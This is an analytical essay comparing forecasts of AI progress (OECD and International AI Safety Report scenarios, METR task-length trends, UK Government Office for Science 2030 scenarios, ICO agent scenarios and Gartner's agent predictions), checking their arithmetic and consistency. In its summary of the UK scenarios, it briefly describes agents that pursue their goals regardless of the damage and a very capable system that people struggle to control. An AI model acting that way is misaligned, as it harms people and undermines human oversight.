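The authors call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary" and give results for other rates. If each doubling came 30% faster, the accelerated scenario would arrive in 2027. It could arrive in 2034 at 3%, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

Some rows in the paper are less consistent. For self-driving, the printed inputs give about 11 hours after 56 months if progress continues, but the paper lists one day, perhaps because that row starts from an earlier measurement. For scientific questions, it lists "more than one month" if progress slows and "1 month" if progress continues, which must be a mistake.

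### Changing the doubling time

METR (2026) published its re-estimate of the trend five days before the OECD paper appeared, putting the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months. The table applies the OECD paper's four rules to both doubling times.

| Scenario | Rule | Paper's figure for 2030 | Starting at 7 months | Starting at 4.3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | one more doubling | 4 hours | 4.6 hours | 4.6 hours |
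| Slows | each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 58 hours | 153 hours |
| Continues | constant doubling time | 24 days | 585 hours | 19,000 hours |
| Accelerates | each doubling takes 10% less time | over 1 month | 91,000 hours | infinite by May 2029 |

If progress continues, the faster doubling time raises the projected task length from three and a half months of work to more than nine years, a 32-fold difference. The gap between slowing and continuing progress in the paper's own version is only tenfold, so the doubling time matters more than the choice between those two scenarios. The starting point matters much less, since METR's revision of its GPT-5 estimate from 137 to 214 minutes would raise every finite figure in the table by only 56%.

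Hobbs and colleagues could not have used an estimate that METR published in late January, but METR's original paper had already mentioned a faster recent trend. It projected that between mid-2028 and mid-2030, AI would become able to do software tasks that take a person one working month, or as early as the start of 2027 if the pace of 2024 and 2025 held. A seven-month doubling time was still a defensible choice because, as *METR Time Horizons* notes, only six data points supported the faster pace at the time. But they could have shown both, as they did for the 10%.

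### What has happened since

In the stalled scenario, AI systems in 2030 can complete software tasks of up to 274 minutes with a 50% success rate. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 289 minutes. By that measurement, a model had passed the 2030 figure more than two months before the OECD published its paper.

Fifteen minutes is a tiny margin for this kind of measurement. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and a main contributor to the time-horizon paper, writing for METR (2026), had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The January revision also raised the ceiling. On the new set of tasks, GPT-5's time horizon rose to 214 minutes, which put the ceiling, at twice that figure, at 428. Opus 4.5's rose to 320, so it had not passed the ceiling when both models were measured on the same tasks.

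METR later measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, well above either version of the ceiling, although METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to Lee. Faisal reports a working week for GPT-6 Astra in November. If that means 40 hours, it is more than five times the higher ceiling.

It is also far above the paper's other trajectories. By November 2026, the constant seven-month doubling gives about 8 hours. The accelerating version gives just under 9 and does not reach 40 until late 2027. METR changed its tasks again in November, so the comparison is rough, but that change alone probably doesn't explain a fivefold gap. Most of the gap comes from the slow initial doubling time. Starting from METR's revised estimate for GPT-5 at its release in August 2025, a steady 4.3-month doubling gives almost exactly 40 hours by November 2026, though the closeness of the match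 is partly luck.

The stall scenario is easier to refute than most, because one model above its ceiling is enough, and developers are unlikely to lose the ability to build such a model. The scenario has failed for software tasks, but it is less clear whether it has failed overall, because software work bears mainly on problem solving, which is one of nine indicators. Progress in one field can also be a poor guide to progress in another. In METR's earlier tests, the time horizon for using a computer by sight was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Kinniment and colleagues found that models still did poorly in November on tasks that call for judgement, so the low score for metacognition may not be far out of date.

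The paper also includes variants that allow for uneven progress. In one, AI gets better at coding and mathematics but nothing else. In another, progress stalls in general but agents become better at monitoring their own work, especially in fields such as software with plenty of training data. Someone who still expects a stall could turn to these variants, but would have to give up the main scenario's assumption that agents lose track of long tasks, since an agent that finishes a week's work contradicts it.

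The interviewees expected fast progress in programming, mathematics and digital agents, and slower progress in long-range planning and in tasks whose results are hard to check. METR found a similar pattern in November 2026.

### The International AI Safety Report's projections

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out on the same day as the OECD paper (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). Both documents contain the same four scenarios, but they count as one source because they are not independent. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and was one of the OECD's nine interviewees, and the OECD paper acknowledges input from the Safety Report's writing team.

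*International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises the scenarios without their indicator scores, variants or projected task lengths. It compares the AI systems in the last three scenarios to "useful assistants", "expert collaborators" and "human-level remote workers". These labels are easier to remember than the indicator scores, but vaguer.

The Safety Report uses METR's data to make its own projection for agents, based on the length of tasks they can complete with 80% success. It starts from about 30 minutes and assumes that this length doubles every seven months. If the trend holds, agents could complete software projects lasting hours by 2027 or 2028 and projects lasting days by 2030. The same arithmetic as before gives about three and a half hours in mid-2027 and 128 hours, or 16 eight-hour days, in mid-2030, so "days" is a cautious description.

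The first part came true early, at least on METR's tasks, where Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon was already about four hours in early 2026. But success rates on ordinary work inside OpenAI were much lower. The Safety Report had warned that METR's tasks don't involve the incomplete information and limited resources of real projects, and that an 80% success rate is probably too low for many professional uses. It also noted that there are few projections for fields other than software.

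Its treatment of computing power is less careful. The chapter's summary says the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, while the main text says roughly 3,000-fold. Both figures fit fivefold annual growth, over three years for the first and five for the second.

### Four scenarios and no probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues do not say how likely any of their four scenarios is. They explain that the experts disagreed widely and had little confidence in their own predictions, and that the evidence could not rule out any of them.

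There is a good case for leaving probabilities out, because nine interviews are a weak basis for a percentage and readers tend to forget that once a number is in print. Scenarios are also meant for testing policies against several futures, and a ministry told that one future has a 60% chance may stop preparing for the others.

The four scenarios can be criticized for excluding very little, since they range from a plateau to superhuman AI. The OECD adds that they do not cover every plausible future, and that progress could follow one path until 2027 and then another. It is hard to think of an outcome by 2030 that would prove the whole set wrong.

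The range also gives little help with spending decisions. Suppose a labour ministry could set up a retraining fund for €1 billion, and the fund would save €10 billion if AI matched human office workers by 2030 but nothing otherwise. The fund is worth its cost if the chance of that future is above 10%. The paper calls that future plausible, which could mean 3% or 40%. Defenders of scenarios would suggest an option that works in all four futures, such as a small fund that the ministry can expand quickly. That is sensible where such an option exists, but even a small fund takes money from something else, and the ministry still has to decide how much to spend.

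Low confidence is also a poor reason to give no probabilities, because probabilities can express low confidence. Someone with no idea which scenario is most likely could give each 25%. That would still be informative, since many people would give a stall a far lower probability. The Government Office for Science, for example, has no scenario in which progress stalls. In its slowest scenario, progress continues at a slower pace.

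The OECD paper includes some evidence about how likely the scenarios are. When asked what they expected in 2030, the experts gave answers that matched the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues. The paper reports this in a single sentence and doesn't say how many experts chose each. The Safety Report instead says there is little expert consensus about which path is most likely. Both statements can be true, but a policymaker would want to know that the experts' expectations fell in the middle.

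The OECD may also have institutional reasons for caution. It works largely by consensus among its member governments, and delegations from nine countries commented on this paper. Governments can agree on four plausible scenarios more easily than on a single most likely one. This may help to explain why the range is so wide, though it does not make the scenarios wrong.

Forecasters can put numbers on a similar question, as a pilot study cited in the Safety Report shows. They estimated the probability that AI progress would speed up enough to fit six years of advances, like those from 2018 to 2024, into two. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. The disagreement is useful, and readers will later be able to see which group was closer. Hobbs and colleagues could have asked their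 nine interviewees for the same kind of estimate. Readers would then know how likely the experts had thought a stall was before the software part of that scenario proved wrong.

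## The British government's 2030 scenarios, first and second versions

In 2023, Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030. It replaced them with five new ones on 15 June 2026. Like the OECD, it gave no probabilities, but the changes between the two sets show which of its earlier expectations failed.

Officials wrote the first set of scenarios quickly for an international summit on AI safety in November 2023. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which contains them, is dated January 2024 but came out only in April 2025. It includes a warning that parts of it might soon be out of date.

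### How 32 futures became five

More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government departments contributed to the first set of scenarios. Officials started with 27 open questions about the future of AI and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. For each one, they described two extreme outcomes for 2030. The extremes for capability were AI that responds only when someone calls on it, under human oversight, and AI that acts without human input and sets its own goals.

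Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. To narrow these down, officials used morphological analysis, a method for problems that have many parts and are hard to measure. The analyst lists the parts and the possible states of each, then compares the states two at a time. If two states could not plausibly occur together, the analyst discards every combination that contains both. Suppose the experts decide that very capable AI rules out close cooperation between countries because it would start an arms race. That removes eight of the 32 combinations, since the other three uncertainties can still combine in 2³ = 8 ways. This process left 13 combinations, and the experts voted for the five that seemed most diverse and interesting.

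A few judgements can decide the shortlist. There are 40 pairs of outcomes to compare, but ruling out as few as four cuts the 32 combinations to 13 if those four link the five uncertainties in a chain. Someone who disagreed about one pair could end up with a different shortlist. The vote did not select for likelihood either. Officials deliberately left out mostly favourable futures to test policy against difficult ones, and none of the five scenarios scored above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation.

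The second version has six uncertainties, which would give 64 combinations, but its account of the update includes no new round of elimination and voting. Officials revised the existing scenarios using new research, workshops and outside reviewers. The outside advisers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Hamish Hobbs, first author on the OECD paper. Because Hobbs contributed to both, any agreement between the British and OECD scenarios is weaker evidence than agreement between independent scenarios would be.

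### What the first version expected of agents

Agents were crude in 2023. GO-Science's examples included Auto-GPT, a program that used the language model GPT-4 to split a goal into smaller tasks and carry them out online. An unverified blog reported that it had built an app, but other users found that it often got stuck in a loop of questions and answers. GO-Science left open whether truly autonomous agents would exist by 2030.

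The first version included agents that could complete long, complex tasks, as the best agents of 2026 can, but placed them in the late 2020s. In the scenario "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source developers take the big companies by surprise by combining several narrow programs into agents that plan, learn to use new software and pursue their goals regardless of the damage. The scenario was roughly right about how agents would work, but the big companies built the leading agents themselves, around general-purpose models, and did so years earlier than in the scenario.

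Of the scenarios, "AI Disappoints", the most pessimistic about progress, now looks least accurate on capability. It describes AI systems that still struggle with multi-step tasks in 2030 and usually need close supervision. Its account of adoption has held up better. In the scenario, semi-autonomous agents are used only in organisations that have overcome practical barriers such as unsuitable data and a shortage of skills. Britain has been close to that position. Very few businesses there used agents in early 2025, and most businesses with ten or more employees still used no AI in mid-2026.

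The first version also gave each scenario "turning points" in 2025, which are the easiest part to check:

- In "AI Disappoints", investors abandon AI and cause a brief financial crisis. According to the Government Office for Science, external funding for AI companies actually grew by more than 200% that year.
- In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", a shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow systems. The leading developers kept building general ones.
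- In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", a new model architecture ends doubts about whether larger models will keep improving. The nearest real event was a new way of training models to reason before they answer, so this one was partly right.

The second version has no list of turning points. Both of its slower scenarios still include a market correction, now in 2028. A forecaster who still expects a correction has to move the date, but readers must now wait two more years to check the forecast.

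### What the second version changed

The table compares each scenario's scores, from 1 to 5, in the two versions. It leaves out the sixth uncertainty, labour displacement, which has no score in the first version.

| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
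| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | merged into Take-Off | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| none | Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

An annex to the second version explains six changed scores. The changes correct the first version's logic, and none of the explanations cites an event. Adoption in "Transformation Economy" rose from 3 to 5 because AI cannot displace many workers unless many firms adopt it, which was just as true in 2023. Capability in "Open Frontier" fell from 3 to 1 so that the scenario would represent a slowdown. Safety in "Take-Off" fell from 4 to 1 to match its story, in which people struggle to control a very capable system.

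The annex also omits that capability and safety each fell by a point in "Transformation Economy", and that access rose and use fell by a point in "Take-Off". It gives the new access score for "Slow Burn" as 2, but the scenario itself gives 3.

Officials changed the list of uncertainties at reviewers' suggestion. They separated labour displacement from adoption, because how widely firms use AI and what happens to jobs are different questions. They also moved shortages of chips and data from access to capability, and gave several uncertainties clearer names.

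Events had more influence on the stories. "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn" because outright disappointment now seemed unlikely, even if the most advanced capabilities took longer to arrive. "Open Frontier" gives a central role to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This followed the rise of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025. Officials added "Augmented Growth" to balance the risks with more of the opportunities.

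The government's biggest revision in response to events was to the meaning of its capability scores. The lowest score for 2030 is 1 in both versions, so comparing the scores alone would miss the change. In 2023, a score of 1 meant AI that responds when someone calls on it. In 2026, it means AI that outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity, writes nearly all code, and works in teams of agents that plan, delegate and check each other's work. That is well beyond the first version's AI "Wild West" scenario, which scored 3 and whose main advances were in generating convincing text, voices and video.

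### Has AI already passed the new minimum?

The scenarios "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" share the slowest of three capability trajectories, which is the minimum that the Government Office for Science expects by 2030. On this trajectory, AI can complete tasks that take an experienced person days, in fields where software can check the result. By November 2026, agents could complete software tasks of that length, although they still failed often.

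The middle trajectory, which is meant to continue current trends, also looks slow for software. In 2030, its AI systems complete tasks that take a person "a month or longer". Even if the task length METR measured in February 2026, 12 hours, doubled only every seven months, it would reach a working month by spring 2028. Seven months is the rate in the report's evidence annex, but the figures in the introduction imply a doubling about every three months. There, task length rises from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is seven and a half doublings in 23 months. Officials say that the scenarios draw on many sources and are not an extrapolation of METR's data. This justifies caution about other kinds of work, but it does not explain why software progress should slow in a scenario where the trend continues.

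Scientific discovery is a harder test for the slowest trajectory. At the bottom of the new capability scale, AI supports discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs on its own, and in "Slow Burn" it is still poor at producing new insights in 2030. On 8 September 2026, twelve weeks after the report came out, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The solution proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*.

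On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is poor at new insights.

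The AI systems worked with varying degrees of autonomy. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force. Terence Tao, another mathematician, describes it as heavily AI-assisted, so it is better evidence of collaboration than of autonomy. The October manuscripts are the clearest case of autonomy. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. People chose the problems, and the model solved or made progress on about one in eleven.

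The limit on breakthroughs in "Slow Burn" has no exception for mathematics, and the report lists mathematics among the fields where AI beats experts only from the middle trajectory upwards. Both points weaken the defence that mathematics is a special case because a computer can check a proof. The defence has some support, because the report expects AI to be strongest where checking is easy, METR's November tests support that expectation, and AI has not shown the same independence in laboratory science.

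The minimum was therefore too low in at least one field, though not in all of them. The error is worse because progress in "Slow Burn" slows only after 2028, so officials had allowed for two more years of rapid improvement and still set the limit below what AI did in 2026. They also had a warning in May, the month before publication, when The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946.

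### Capable agents that few people use

The Government Office for Science says its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, because greater reliability creates more uses and more trust. It acknowledges that law, regulation, culture or the way organisations work could keep adoption low even if capability is high, but none of its five scenarios explores that case. In every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more, adoption scores 4 or 5.

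The first version included a scenario, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", that combined very capable AI with limited use. It scored 5 for capability and 2 for use because its agents were powerful but unsafe, and only a minority of people and firms adopted them quickly. Officials merged it into "Take-Off" because the two overlapped, which left the second version without a scenario that had this combination.

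Some of the report's own evidence supports the assumption. The AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI systems to outside tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, the new finance interfaces among them increasingly let the AI act on its own, for example by transferring assets instead of only analysing data. But these figures measure what developers offered, and are weak evidence of how many people used it. The same annex also cites a study that counts against the assumption, in which 90% of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even when they rated the AI's advice more highly.

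The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in Britain, published scenarios in January 2026 that vary capability and adoption separately. They look two to five years ahead. ICO's *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI* sets out four:

| | Low capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|
| **High adoption** | Just good enough to be everywhere | Ubiquitous agents |
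| **Low adoption** | Scarce, simple agents | Agents in waiting |

In "Agents in waiting", agents have overcome many of their technical limits, but most organisations hold back because of cost, public distrust, unclear liability or worries about confidential data. Pilots succeed but don't lead to wider use, and some employees use agents without permission. When the report came out, William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO (2026), said that people would need assurances about their personal information before they trusted agents.

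Separating the two variables also shows that a regulator should prepare for harm from agents that work well, not only for errors. In "Just good enough to be everywhere", firms deploy unreliable agents under pressure from marketing and competition, and most of the harm comes from mistakes, such as sending personal data to the wrong person. In the two high-capability scenarios, the harm comes mainly from agents that work well, for example when someone uses one to gather everything known about a neighbour.

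At the low end of the ICO's capability scale, agents are not much more sophisticated than chatbots, which is close to the technology of early 2026. Software agents are already more capable than that, so for programming the question is which of the two high-capability scenarios comes closer. An agent that handles week-long tasks but often gets them wrong doesn't fit in either column of the grid, because the ICO counts both autonomy and reliability as parts of capability, while acknowledging that they may not improve together. The grid also doesn't show how much people let agents decide, because adoption here means only how widely agents are used. The Government Office for Science considers both, but combines them in a single adoption score.

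### Leaving out British policy

Both versions leave out British policy so that departments can test their own proposals. No scenario can therefore come true exactly as written, and GO-Science called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

The scenarios exclude intervention by the British government, which weakens them more on deployment than on capabilities. The government's decisions are among the main influences on deployment, since liability law affects whether firms are willing to let agents act alone, and ministers largely decide what public services buy. The Government Office for Science itself says that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, especially if distrust leads the government to intervene. "Augmented Growth" also includes transformed public services and better healthcare through AI, which is hard to imagine without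 government action. The exclusion matters less for capabilities because the leading developers are mostly American and Chinese, and the scenarios do include what those countries' governments do.

The usual defence is that a scenario only has to expose weak policies, which an unlikely future can do as well as a likely one. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced the forecast *AI 2027*, argues that many proposals for governing advanced AI fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help. A department might find, for instance, that its retraining scheme fails in "Transformation Economy" because it assumes that displaced workers can move into office jobs. It could notice this without knowing how likely that scenario was.

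If this is their purpose, the scenarios are best judged by whether they improved policies. Officials say departments across government have used the first set and that it is in regular demand. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) explains how departments should use the new set, but gives no example of a policy that either set changed.

The second version contains one detailed case study, from the Department of Health and Social Care. The department adapted the scenarios to health and care, then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others about the scenarios' credibility and risks. It used the answers to refine the scenarios. This shows that a department took the exercise seriously, but the case study mentions no decision that changed as a result.

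The department also treated advanced AI as a given and used only "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off". By leaving out the two slower scenarios, it in effect made the kind of judgement about likelihood that the Government Office for Science had declined to make. All three remaining scenarios have high adoption, so the exercise did not cover a health service that could have very capable AI but hardly uses it, although public attitudes hold back AI in healthcare in both of the discarded scenarios.

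## Gartner's predictions for AI agents

The research firm Gartner puts a number and a date on its predictions, whereas the OECD and the Government Office for Science describe possible futures without assigning probabilities. Gartner announces many of its predictions in free press releases, which makes them easy to quote.

Gartner made three of its best-known predictions about agents in one June 2025 release and another that August (Gartner, 2025). Its 2026 predictions cover governments and very large companies. The broadest, reported by IT-Online, covers agents of every kind.

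| Published | Prediction | Starting point | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 25 June 2025 | Organisations will cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects | none | end of 2027 |
| Gartner, 25 June 2025 | Agentic AI will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously | 0% in 2024 | 2028 |
| Gartner, 25 June 2025 | 33% of enterprise software applications will include agentic AI | under 1% in 2024 | 2028 |
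| Gartner, 26 August 2025 | 40% of enterprise applications will have task-specific AI agents | under 5% in 2025 | end of 2026 |
| Gartner, 17 March 2026 | At least 80% of governments will use agents to automate routine decisions | none | 2028 |
| Gartner, 28 April 2026 | The average global Fortune 500 company will have over 150,000 agents in use | under 15 in 2025 | 2028 |
| IT-Online, September 2026 | More than 10 billion autonomous agents will "clog public services" | none | end of 2030 |

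Four of the deadlines are "by 2028", which could mean the start or the end of that year. A twelve-month difference matters in forecasts that run for only two or three years.

### Business software: 33% by 2028 or 40% by 2026

The two predictions about business software are hard to reconcile. In June 2025, Gartner expected 33% of applications to include agentic AI by 2028. Two months later, it expected 40% to have agents by the end of 2026. The same Gartner analyst, Anushree Verma, commented on both. If the two figures measure the same thing, they imply that the share of applications with agents will fall after 2026, which is surely not what Gartner meant.

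Gartner may have revised its forecast over the summer. The starting points are consistent with this, since under 1% in 2024 and under 5% in 2025 could describe the same quantity. But Gartner did not mention a revision in August, and this would be a large change in two months.

Alternatively, "agentic AI" may mean something more advanced than a "task-specific agent". In August, Gartner predicted that single agents would arrive in 2026, agents that work together within an application in 2027, and networks of agents that work across applications in 2028. The figures are compatible if the 33% refers to the later stages. This reading is more charitable, but in June Verma contrasted agents only with assistants and simple automation, and did not distinguish between kinds of agent.

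Gartner's wording also shifts within the August release. The headline figure is 40%, but further down it becomes "up to 40%", which would be true even if the share were 6%. For large companies, the forecast in Gartner's own release is "over 150,000" agents, but the Greek technology site Infocom reports it as up to 150,000, which turns a minimum into a maximum.

The deadline for the 40% prediction is the end of this month, and the result will depend heavily on how one counts applications. If a dozen big suppliers add agents to software that nearly every large company runs, most installed applications could have agents while most products on the market still have none. An application also counts as soon as its maker adds an agent, even if no customer turns the agent on. Gartner seems to expect a long delay between adding agents and earning money from them. It put agentic AI at 2% of revenue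 from enterprise applications in 2025, and its best case for 2035 is about 30%.

Gartner uses the term "agent washing" for rebranding older products, such as chatbots, assistants and scripted automation, as agents without giving them any substantial ability to act by themselves. It estimates that only about 130 of the "thousands" of sellers are genuine. If there were even 2,000 sellers, this estimate implies that more than nine in ten were agent washing in 2025.

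A fair test would take a fixed sample of, say, 200 business applications, try each one, and classify it by Gartner's own distinction, in which an assistant depends on a person's input while an agent can carry out a complex task from start to finish. Relying on suppliers' brochures instead would produce a much higher figure. The forecast of 40% in December 2026 is easy to believe if the brochures are accepted, but much more demanding under Gartner's stricter rule. Gartner's releases do not include a list of applications that would let an outsider check the figure.

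### What counts as a decision

Gartner's prediction that agents will make 15% of day-to-day work decisions is its most interesting, because it concerns how much people delegate, but it is also the hardest to measure.

A hypothetical accounts office handles 100 invoices a day. Each one must be matched to an order, checked for duplication, assigned to a budget and approved for payment. An agent does the first three jobs for every invoice but approves only the ten simplest payments, and people approve the other 90. If only approvals count as decisions, the agent makes 10% of them, which is less than Gartner predicted. If all four steps count, it makes 310 of 400 decisions, or 78%, which is about five times the predicted share.

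Offices do not record most of the decisions that people make, so there is no total against which to measure Gartner's 15%. The 2024 figure of 0% required no count because agents hardly existed. An estimate for 2028 will need a definition of a decision and a survey, and employees would still have to guess how many decisions they and their software make.

Another Gartner prediction allows a rough check on whether 15% is plausible. Infocom reports that Gartner expects half of organisations to run their IT operations through agents with minimal human involvement by 2030, up from nearly 0% in 2026. If growth is linear, 25% of organisations will do so in 2028. If no other organisations let agents make decisions in IT operations, agents would have to make 60% of these decisions in the organisations that do, to bring the average to 15%. Other organisations will presumably delegate some decisions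 too, so the two forecasts do not contradict each other. But IT departments are likely to be among the earliest users of agents, and other departments would have to keep up with them for the overall share to reach 15%.

Gartner's analysts also differ in emphasis. On 2 April 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028 over half of enterprises would stop paying for AI that only assists and would prefer systems with authority to act. According to Infocom, Max Goss, the analyst who presented the forecast of 150,000 agents later that month, expects people to remain involved for security and governance reasons. He also expects slower progress in tightly regulated fields such as finance and health.

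### Counting governments and agents

The prediction about governments has a similar weakness. A "government" could be a country, a province or a town council, and any of them might count if a single office used an agent to sort parking appeals. Governments could therefore well reach the predicted 80% by 2028 without much change in how they work.

The survey that accompanies the prediction does not support the figure. Gartner questioned 138 people in government organisations between July and September 2025, and the published results cover obstacles and priorities. For example, 41% mentioned separate strategies in different departments and 31% mentioned old computer systems. If anything, these answers are reasons to expect slow adoption.

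Gartner also predicts that by 2029, 70% of government agencies will require a "human in the loop" for all automated decisions that affect services to citizens. Gartner's explanation suggests that people would handle exceptions, appeals and high-risk cases, which is consistent with the first prediction. If an official instead had to approve every decision, the agents in most agencies would only be making recommendations, and "automate" in the first prediction would be an overstatement.

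The forecast of 150,000 agents per company at least concerns something companies could count. Growth from fewer than 15 agents to more than 150,000 in three years would be more than a 10,000-fold increase. The number of agents would have to double about every 2.7 months, which is faster than even the recent doubling of METR's time horizons. This is possible, since copying an agent costs far less than improving one. A company with 100,000 employees would have 150,000 agents if its employees set up an average of 1.5 agents each.

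But in that case many of the agents would be trivial. According to Infocom, Goss mentioned summarising documents for employees as one current use, which sounds much like the work of the assistants that Gartner elsewhere refuses to call agents. Gartner told the site that it based the estimate on several surveys and usage data. It offers less support for most of these predictions, but nobody can check what the surveys counted without seeing them.

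In July, Gartner (2026) itself cast doubt on the value of such counts. It predicted that by 2028 agents would outnumber salespeople ten to one, but that fewer than 40% of salespeople would say agents had made them more productive. The productivity prediction is one of the better-designed ones because a survey can settle it. It also separates the usefulness of agents from their number, which most of the others do not.

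The figure of 10 billion agents by 2030 is more than one for every person on Earth. If every company in the Fortune Global 500 had 150,000 agents, they would have 75 million in total, or less than 1% of that figure. Nearly all the rest would have to belong to smaller firms, governments and individuals. Gartner reasons that agents will find benefits and permits their users qualify for and apply for them with almost no effort. It makes sense for benefits offices to prepare for this whether or not there are 10 billion agents. It is also unclear whether the forecast means that all 10 billion will deal with public services or only that they will exist.

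### How Gartner produces a prediction

Gartner calls a dated prediction a "strategic planning assumption". In the early 2000s, it gave these assumptions probabilities. In *HCM, ERM and B2E Scenario*, a Gartner presentation on managing staff, Holincheck (2002) gave a 0.7 probability that by 2004 more than two-thirds of the world's 1,000 largest companies would have a formal programme of online services for employees. Other assumptions in the same slides had probabilities of 0.6 or 0.8.

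Gartner's older predictions stated probabilities, so anyone could give them a Brier score. A prediction at 0.7 scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it fails, so a forecaster who always says 0.7 has to be right more than 60% of the time to beat one who always says 0.5. The recent press releases give no probabilities, but a prediction with a probability can still be hard to score. Holincheck also gave 0.7 to the claim that companies using "all sources of talent" would outperform the rest, without giving a date or a measure of performance.

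Gartner's analysts do not necessarily aim for accuracy. In *100 Data & Analytics Predictions Through 2026*, a Gartner webinar presentation, Duncan (2022) told clients: "The point of an SPA [strategic planning assumption] is not to be right!" The predictions were meant to provoke thought, and clients could use them to test their strategies. Duncan added that predictions for more distant dates were less likely to come true. Gartner (2016) similarly described its main annual list of predictions as "a provocative look at what might happen".

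By that standard, a prediction should not be criticised for failing. But a company offering provocations has no need to write "by 2028, 33%", and nothing in the press release suggests that the number is meant to stimulate discussion. Duncan knew how people used the numbers. A poll in the same webinar asked clients about this, and one of the possible answers was as "quotable quotes" that make a business case more credible.

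The best outside account of how Gartner's analysts work is *The business of expectations* (Pollock and Williams, 2010), by two sociologists who followed the firm over several years. It describes analysts who talk constantly with the people who buy and use software, and who use what one client tells them about a late or expensive project as evidence in their conversation with the next. A senior analyst told Pollock and Williams that each publication took 42 days and needed two reviews by colleagues and another by the leader of the field. Up to 16 or 17 people might review a controversial one.

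Pollock and Williams found that Gartner took more care with some claims than with others. Analysts worked hard on the Magic Quadrant, a chart that ranks competing suppliers, and defended it firmly, because a poor position could reduce a supplier's sales. General predictions about the future seemed to receive much less work. Pollock and Williams call them "visions let loose", because analysts launch them and then neither develop nor defend them.

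Pollock and Williams watched one analyst review his old predictions in front of more than 200 people at a conference. In 1996 he had predicted that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. About ten years later, he asked for a show of hands, and very few people thought it had happened even by then. A few more raised their hands when he asked who offered courses taught partly online, and he concluded that part of the prediction was on its way. He had also expected a new online university to have a dramatic effect on higher education. It had not, but he argued that it had succeeded by making other universities think about technology. The audience laughed along, and the researchers saw no sign that the failures harmed his reputation.

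The scene is good evidence about incentives, though it comes from one analyst's talk two decades ago. Internal reviewers can catch a weak argument before publication, but they can't learn which kinds of prediction tend to fail unless someone later checks the predictions against what happened. Gartner has done this at least once, when it assessed the accuracy of six of its planning assumptions about open-source software from January 1999, according to *Gartner's predictions for Linux and open source*.

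Some of Gartner's competitors routinely review their past predictions in public. Forrester's *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* lists hits and misses from the previous year. In its *Tech Predictions Accuracy Challenge*, Nucleus Research claims that 94.2% of its 120 predictions over 12 years were right, and complains that Gartner has never shown a track record. Both firms mark their own work, and a score of 94% may only mean that the predictions were easy. But a published list at least lets outsiders dispute the marking.

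### Why Gartner predicts both growth and failure

Gartner describes itself as a partner to both "C-Level executives and technology providers", so its customers include companies that buy agents and companies that sell them. Readers have some grounds to suspect that it exaggerates to please the sellers. In an August 2025 release, Gartner told software executives that they had three to six months to settle their strategy for agents or risk falling behind.

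Gartner's sceptical predictions count against that suspicion. A firm that wanted only to please sellers would be unlikely to say that nearly all of them were agent washing, or that over 40% of their customers' projects would be cancelled. Verma also advised buyers to use agents only where the value was clear, and said that many supposed uses for agents did not need one.

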